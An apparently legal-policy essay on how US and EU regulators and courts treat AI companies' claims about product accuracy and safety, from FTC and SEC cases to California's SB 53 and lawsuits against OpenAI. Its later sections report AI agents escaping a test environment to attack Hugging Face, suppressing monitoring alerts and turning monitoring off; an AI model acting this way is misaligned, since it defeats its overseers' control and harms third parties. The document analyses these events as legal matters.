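Evolv paid nothing, and the FTC announced no payment by IntelliVision or Workado. One reason is *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a unanimous 2021 Supreme Court decision about a payday lending business. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency go directly to federal court for an injunction. The FTC had also used it for years to recover money, and had won $1.27 billion in this case. The Court held that an injunction can only restrain present or future violations, so Section 13(b) does not allow the FTC to take back past profits or refund customers.

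The FTC can now obtain refunds for an ordinary false claim only through Section 19 of the FTC Act, which requires an administrative order and proof of dishonesty or fraud. An internal email about an adverse finding could help provide that proof and lead to large refunds.

The Evolv order tested how far an injunction can go. It lets certain schools cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023, unless they had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected that this rewrote contracts and effectively gave schools a refund. Ferguson thought it was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority but acceptable, because it only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts it had won through deception.

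Suppose a school district signed a three-year contract at $100,000 a year and cancelled after paying for the first year. It would avoid the remaining $200,000 but would not get back the first $100,000. A right to cancel would be worth almost nothing to a family with a monthly chatbot subscription, since most families can cancel anyway.

A company that breaks its order could have to pay much more. When the FTC announced the Workado settlement, the maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation. These three orders don't expose other AI companies to penalties, however, because settlements don't count as litigated cases.

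### From fake reviews to "steering"

The FTC's policy on AI has changed since 2024, though its policy on false claims has changed little. In September 2024, it announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five actions that included a case against Rytr over fake reviews. The resulting order barred Rytr from offering a review-writing service. The agency withdrew the order in December 2025, concluding that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

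Nobody had accused Rytr of exaggerating how well its product worked. Ferguson, who had dissented in that case, supported the Evolv and IntelliVision settlements and was chairman when the FTC approved Workado's. The withdrawal helps companies whose customers misuse a general tool but does little for a company that misreports its own test results.

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It asked the companies how they test for harm to children and teenagers, before and after release, and what they tell users and parents about the risks. The answers could give the agency both a company's adverse findings and its safety statements.

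The FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026 takes deception in a new direction. President Trump had ordered the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the draft, in which the FTC argues that:

1. consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim at truthful and accurate answers
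2. they have no reason to expect undisclosed ideological aims
3. a developer that secretly steers answers towards such aims may therefore deceive them, even if it does so to comply with state law

The FTC cites Colorado's AI law as an example because it can make companies liable for discriminatory outcomes. The agency says a developer might distort a factual answer to avoid that liability.

Supporters can compare such a chatbot to the car with an undisclosed top speed of 35 miles per hour, since users cannot see a chatbot's training, just as drivers cannot see inside the engine. Ferguson also presented the policy as a way to advance American dominance in AI, a political argument that adds nothing to the legal one.

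In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objects that the draft does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. He argues that "steering" is what the Supreme Court calls editing, which the First Amendment protects. In 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to judge the news itself. Fentonmiller also doubts that disclosure would solve the problem. Truthly, a Catholic chatbot, discloses its religious outlook but also promises users the truth, and a customer might not know how to reconcile the two.

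His point about evidence is the most damaging. The FTC could check Workado's claimed 98.3% against a test, but it has no comparable measure of how much ideology users expect in an answer. The First Amendment argument is weaker when a developer advertises accuracy while its internal evaluations show that its model slants the facts. The accuracy claim would then be an ordinary false claim, which the FTC could challenge without a new policy.

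The draft also raises a difficult question about safety training, which trains models for aims other than accuracy. A chatbot that openly refuses to describe methods of suicide should not deceive anyone, because it has not given a false answer, but one that invents a false answer to discourage the user is a harder case.

The comment period closed on July 31, 2026. When it published the draft, the FTC did not say whether or when it would issue a final version. A final policy statement would explain how the agency reads Section 5, but it would not bind courts and could not repeal Colorado's law.

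### The 2026 investigation

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, noted that AI leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before. The investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).

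Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident therefore cannot be the only reason for the investigation, although the FTC may have since added it. Two days before the FTC confirmed the investigation, OpenAI had halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did poorly in safety tests. A company that halts a release over poor test results is in a better position than one that releases the model anyway, but the FTC could still ask what tests of earlier models had shown.

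The FTC's legal theory is known only in outline. A senior official told ABC News that the FTC was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts, a phrase that covers nearly everything in Section 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Neither ABC nor CBS named every company involved or described the conduct at issue. The FTC also planned to request information from METR, which evaluates AI models, possibly because METR holds test results that the FTC wants to compare with the developers' own. Such a request does not mean that the FTC suspects METR of anything.

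The FTC would need a misleading safety statement to bring a deception case, and injured consumers to bring an unfairness case. The known victims of escaped AI agents include companies whose systems the agents broke into. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers, but a technology platform that suffers a break-in fits that category less naturally.

Walker reports that Ferguson had recently accused AI firms of trying to frighten Americans into supporting regulation that would keep out smaller competitors. If he believes that, he might suspect the companies of exaggerating their products' dangers. An investigation could in principle test this, since internal evaluations would show whether the public warnings were too strong or too weak.

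The subpoenas that Washenko reported on October 15 gave the FTC a way to obtain those evaluations, but they do not show that the agency has found a violation. ABC noted that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, but a first violation of Section 5 does not carry them unless one of the exceptions applies.

### The SEC's cases against "AI washing"

The SEC has brought its own cases over exaggerated AI claims, a practice that lawyers call *AI washing*. Four of them show the range.

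| Company | What it claimed | What the SEC found or alleged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphia, an investment adviser (2024) | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would succeed | It had not built that capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
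| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company (2025) | Its drive-through system removed the need for staff to take orders | Most orders needed human help | Order to stop, with no penalty |
| Nate, a shopping app (2025) | Its AI completed online purchases automatically | Workers abroad completed them by hand | Civil and criminal fraud charges against the founder |

Delphia's case has the clearest contradiction between what a company knew and what it told the public. Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used clients' data as it claimed, but it kept making the claim in some of its marketing until 2023. The SEC did not have to prove scienter, because investment advisers can be liable for negligent misstatements to clients.

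Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million from investors. Prosecutors alleged that the app's true automation rate was effectively zero. Anyone with access to that simple internal measurement could have seen that the pitch was false.

Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chairman in April 2025, has kept fraud involving AI among the agency's priorities. A unit for cyber and emerging technologies, which the SEC set up in February 2025, handles such cases. But Atkins has resisted special disclosure rules for AI, arguing that existing rules already require companies to tell investors about any material development. The SEC will therefore probably pursue developers for false statements about tests without prescribing which tests they must report.

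### Overstated ability and understated danger

Most of these cases concern companies that overstated what their products could do. A developer with an adverse finding may instead have played down something dangerous that its product can do.

For some products, a claim about safety is also a claim about performance. A scanner that misses knives is both less capable and less safe than its maker claimed, and so is medical software that produces a made-up diagnosis. The FTC and Texas could treat claims about such products as ordinary performance claims. A claim that a chatbot is "safe 99% of the time" is also a performance claim, because it describes how well the chatbot's safeguards work.

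A general AI model can also do everything its developer advertises and still be dangerous. Suppose a developer tells the public that its model gives "no meaningful help" to someone trying to make a biological weapon, while its own evaluation shows that novices with the model complete twice as many of the necessary steps as those without it. The developer has understated its model's ability, but the legal test for deception would be the same as if it had overstated it.

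It would be harder to prove that a safety claim is false. NIST could rank IntelliVision's algorithm against more than a hundred others, but researchers cannot run a realistic test of a biological attack, and they disagree about how much a laboratory exercise reveals. A misled customer may also suffer no loss, since a subscriber who uses the model to write emails gets what they paid for and the danger falls on other people. The FTC could still seek an order, but a consumer who had to show a financial loss would struggle to do so.

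The cases also depend on the company having made a claim. If Workado had sold its detector without advertising a 98.3% accuracy rate, the FTC would have had no claim to compare with the students' results. Of these companies, only Pieces agreed to a general duty to disclose its products' known risks, and its settlement binds no one else.

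## Rules written for AI developers and the first suits over their safety assurances

Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish information about severe risks and has prohibited them from misleading the public about those risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is better known as SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it is the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

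### Who SB 53 covers and what it requires

A model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. A data centre with 30,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 96 days to reach that total. Most of the duties apply to *large* frontier developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

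SB 53 is about *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

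The law firms ZwillGen, DLA Piper (2025) and Davis Wright Tremaine, the last in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), have summarised the main duties of a large developer:

| Duty | Who sees the information |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a framework explaining how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and review it every year | The public |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators | The public, although the company may redact trade secrets and security details |
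| Summarise its assessments of the risk from using its models internally, normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |

A system card can serve as the required public report. The reporting duty means developers must disclose some adverse findings, whereas *Macquarie* lets them stay silent about all of them under Rule 10b-5(b). However, the duty covers only catastrophic risk.

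Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept assessments of internal use confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The second change matters because a developer may run its most powerful models internally for months before releasing them.

The legislators also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if someone dies or suffers a bodily injury. A model that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody might not qualify. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

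### When a misleading statement breaks SB 53

California's SB 53 prohibits a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it complies with its own framework, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The developer in the earlier example announced that its model gave "no meaningful help" with biological weapons, although its own evaluation showed otherwise. Because the announcement is about catastrophic risk, the ban would apply if the developer is large. The ban has an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The developer would have a good argument for the exception if outside biologists had reviewed the test and found a serious flaw, but a poor one if its spokesperson sincerely believed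 the announcement and had never asked the safety team. Section 5 has no such exception when the FTC seeks only an order.

SB 53 probably does not cover the chatbot slogan "safe 99% of the time". An unsafe reply about self-harm can contribute to a death, but not to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. Even the 9,000 unsafe conversations a month in the earlier estimate would be separate events. The developer may also be too small for the law to apply, or its model may have taken too little computing power to train.

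Another California statute, SB 243, fits the slogan better. Also in force since January 1, 2026, it requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to publish details of the protocol. Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But the law covers only chatbots that can sustain a relationship with the user, and it excludes some that companies use only for purposes such as customer service.

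A commenter on the LessWrong post worried that SB 53 rewards developers for not discussing catastrophic risk, since staying silent avoids any false statement. The mandatory reports limit this problem, and the good-faith exception should protect a researcher who gives an honest estimate in an interview. But a cautious legal department might still prefer the researcher to decline the interview, and SB 53 does not prevent that.

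Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. The maximum is small for a company with billions in revenue.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's own framework required safeguards at that risk level to keep a model from acting against the company's intentions, and OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied with the law.

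### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

OpenAI had a framework before any law required one. SB 53 made such frameworks close to regulations, because a large developer can now be penalized for breaking its own published framework, even if nobody relied on it. A company can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. For example, replacing "we will test every model with outside experts" with "we may consult outside experts where appropriate" would remove almost all of the duty.

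Deception law can also make a voluntary promise enforceable. The Privacy Shield, an arrangement for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States, was voluntary for American companies. But for years the FTC brought cases against companies that told customers they were taking part when they had let their certification lapse or had never completed it.

The accord that AI leaders signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, could work the same way. It is voluntary, so a company does not break the law merely by signing it and doing nothing. But if a developer that signed it tells hospitals "independent auditors check our safety tests" when no auditor has started work, that is a false statement about a present fact, and the FTC or a state could challenge it like any other.

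A promise such as "We will hire an auditor next year" is harder to challenge, because companies sometimes change their plans in good faith. A plaintiff could show that the developer never intended to keep the promise, or that it left the promise on its website after deciding to break it. An internal email cancelling the audit would help prove either. If the developer had copied the promise into its SB 53 framework, California could seek a penalty for the missed audit itself.

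### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, it applies to large developers of frontier models and requires them to publish a safety framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. The act also resembles SB 53 in covering disasters, so it would do little about the chatbot slogan.

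The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a *systemic risk* if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to regulators. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving misleading information in response to a request, so it could punish a developer for leaving an adverse finding out of its answer.

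The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits the slogan much better. Under the directive, even a factually correct advertisement is misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a decision such as whether to buy. The directive also covers omitting material information that the consumer needs. A court or regulator can ask a company to prove a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the company cannot. The developer would have to explain why it chose the 99% result over the 82% one.

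### Could federal law override the state rules?

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress could override SB 53, but a comprehensive AI bill was still pending there in mid-November 2026, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. In some circumstances, developers may meet SB 53's incident-reporting duty by following federal rules instead, according to DLA Piper.

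If Congress overrode SB 53, states might still be able to enforce their general laws against deception, as Maine's law survived the federal labelling law in the light cigarette case. That would depend on how broadly Congress wrote the new law.

### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models left a test environment and attacked the platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. He objects to how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public about them.

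The table sets out the contradiction that California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the opening pages of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to California | What California alleges |
| --- | --- |
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | For weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources |
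| It monitored its models robustly | It says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later |
| It tested models in environments secure enough to keep them from breaking out | It kept experimenting despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections while training and experimenting |

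The words "ignored or missed" cover two different situations. If OpenAI's staff saw the signs and carried on, the company had an adverse finding and acted against it. If they missed the signs, the company had no such finding, but its oversight was not constant. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from the victim, which supports its argument that it did not know but undermines the assurance that it was watching.

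OpenAI has a reasonable answer to the allegation that it removed protections. To learn what a model can do, a developer has to test it without the safeguards that would make it refuse. The state has a stronger case if it focuses on containment, because a company that removes a model's safeguards has more reason to make sure the model cannot escape.

OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Whether this shows what the company knew when it gave its safety assurances depends on when it discovered the incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks after July. If OpenAI found most of the incidents in a later search of its records, they help show that its assurances were wrong, but not that it knew so at the time. The number of tests also matters, since 80 failures in a million tests would be a rate of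 0.008%. Even if the rate was low, OpenAI would still face the charge that it failed to notice some of the failures for days.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports two later findings that Bonta cites. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Because OpenAI published both findings, they are weak evidence of concealment. They could support Bonta's request for a court order, because they suggest the problem persists, and they would make any new promise of "robust monitoring" risky.

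Bonta filed the suit without seeing much of OpenAI's internal evidence. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) reports that he served an investigative subpoena on September 30 and alleges that the company "failed to substantially comply". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta says he received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The states suing Meta had emails and research slides that showed what particular executives knew. California will need discovery to find out whether OpenAI has similar evidence.

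### What California has to prove about the assurances

Under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), Bonta has to show only that the assurances were likely to mislead the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The vaguest assurances are the easiest to defend, because a phrase like "appropriate safeguards" could be puffery. "Constant oversight" is a factual claim that can be shown to be true or false.

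People sometimes care how a company behaves even when its product works well. OpenAI could argue that its customers do not care how it tests unreleased models, since someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails gets the same service however secure the test environment is. But in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let shoppers sue over locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A.", even though nothing was wrong with the locks, because some buyers care where a product comes from. Nike's customers might likewise have cared about conditions in its factories. A business about to give OpenAI's agents access to its own computers has an even better reason to care whether the company can control them.

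Bonta also alleges that the testing itself was an unfair practice. The state has to address the benefits of testing models for dangerous abilities, which developers do partly to protect the public. A ruling that made such tests too risky would do harm. A court could avoid this by requiring OpenAI to isolate and monitor its tests better, without restricting what it tests for.

According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta says that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, which explains how it handles severe risks. A company can violate SB 53 just by breaking a framework it has published under that law. The title page of Bonta's complaint cites only the UCL and a nuisance statute, but he could try to use SB 53 through the UCL's ban on unlawful practices.

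He is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each UCL violation, and the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts only 80 losses of control, the maximum is $200,000 per defendant. If it counts 100,000 Californians who received a misleading assurance, the maximum is $250 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over deceptive marketing for pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted the marketing materials the company circulated and imposed $1,250 for each violation. If the court used that method here, OpenAI's penalty would depend on how many times it distributed its assurances.

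Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky. The federal government could not obtain the tobacco companies' past profits under RICO, but that limit does not apply to a claim under California law.

### Are OpenAI's tests a public nuisance?

Bonta's nuisance claim depends only on whether OpenAI's conduct interferes substantially and unreasonably with the public's rights, not on what the company told anyone. He argues that a future loss of control could affect anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection. According to Barmann, the state's fears include interference with power grids, hospitals and banks.

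The state has a stronger argument on control than it would in a typical product case. Unlike the lead paint manufacturers in Rhode Island, who no longer controlled their product, OpenAI was running the agents itself when they attacked Hugging Face. The attack did not involve a customer who had bought the model or a criminal who had misused it.

Bonta may find it harder to show that the public has suffered an interference. A break-in at one company is a wrong against that company, and the disasters he describes have not happened. California courts can stop a nuisance that is only threatened, but they want evidence that the harm is likely. OpenAI could also argue that it has fixed the problem and that a court has nothing left to remedy, and Bonta would point to the later incidents in response.

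OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general.

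Pusateri's point about other labs is relevant to whether OpenAI was careless. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress from groups such as METR that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If nobody has a better method, OpenAI can argue that it did what a reasonable developer would do. But the argument does not help with the deception claim, because an assurance can be false even if competitors have the same weakness. It also makes it harder for OpenAI to call the attack a surprise, because a problem every lab knew about is easier to foresee. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes Bonta as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

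### Suing over warnings instead of reassurances

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits brought a UCL case on almost the opposite theory. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes the executives' warnings and comments, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It does not accuse the executives of hiding the danger.

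The plaintiffs argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems and keep making them more powerful anyway. Because this is a claim of unfair conduct and the plaintiffs treat the companies' public statements as admissions, they don't need to show that private findings contradicted those statements.

The statements vary greatly in their value as evidence. The groups quote Anthropic's amended prospectus, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This warning is recent and specific, and it appears in a formal filing. They also quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". He made it before OpenAI existed, so it shows what he feared then but can't show what OpenAI's tests have found. Mark Zuckerberg's acknowledgement that superhuman AI raises safety concerns is so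 mild that almost any executive could have made it.

A chief executive's estimate of the chance of disaster also differs from an internal evaluation. If Dario Amodei thinks there is a 25% chance that the future of AI will go very badly, he may be thinking about governments, terrorists and other companies as well as Anthropic's models. A court would still need evidence about what each defendant is doing and what harm that conduct is likely to cause.

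Unlike Bonta, the groups must show that they lost money or property to sue under the UCL. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverts staff time and other resources to respond to an unfair practice, but not if it uses them only for the lawsuit. Each group will have to show what resources it used and why. They are asking for an injunction, not damages, so if they win, the judge would have to decide what five of the world's largest AI developers must stop doing.

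If the theory succeeded, it could discourage executives from warning the public, just as liability for test results could discourage testing. A court could reduce that effect by giving little weight to general predictions and more to what a company knew about a particular system. California's case also uses OpenAI's warnings, but more narrowly. Bonta notes that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and argues that it should have foreseen one from its own models.

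### Suits over harm to chatbot users

Families have brought cases closer to the chatbot example. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They sued under the UCL as well as for defective design, negligence and failure to warn. They alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

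If the allegation about the flags is correct, it is strong evidence that OpenAI could have recognised that one user was in danger. It is weaker evidence of deception. To support that claim, the family would need to compare what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT's safety with what its tests had shown by then. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but it published this on the day the Raines sued, more than four months after Adam died, so the acknowledgement does not settle what the tests had shown earlier.

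Bonta had raised concerns about the case before he sued OpenAI himself. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that he and Delaware's attorney general wrote to the company's board about chatbots and children. Bonta accepted that perfection was "impossible" but said Adam Raine's death was avoidable. A legal standard along those lines would require a company to deal with failures it could prevent, but not to build a chatbot that never fails.

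In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died. One of her claims was under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. A federal judge allowed that claim and most of her others to continue in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had deceived its users.

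Florida used the same Act when it sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. The state alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that they ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Those allegations fit the pattern of a safety statement that contradicts an adverse finding, but Florida will have to produce the internal warnings and show that they concerned the same risks as the assurances.

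PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. An internal warning would matter differently to each. To prove fraudulent misrepresentation, Florida needs evidence that the speaker knew the assurance was false, so a warning that never reached Altman would do little to make him personally liable. The state can show that a practice was deceptive without that evidence, but the civil penalties it wants, up to $10,000 per violation, apply only to wilful violations. Under Florida law, a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive, so an ignored email from a safety researcher could be enough.
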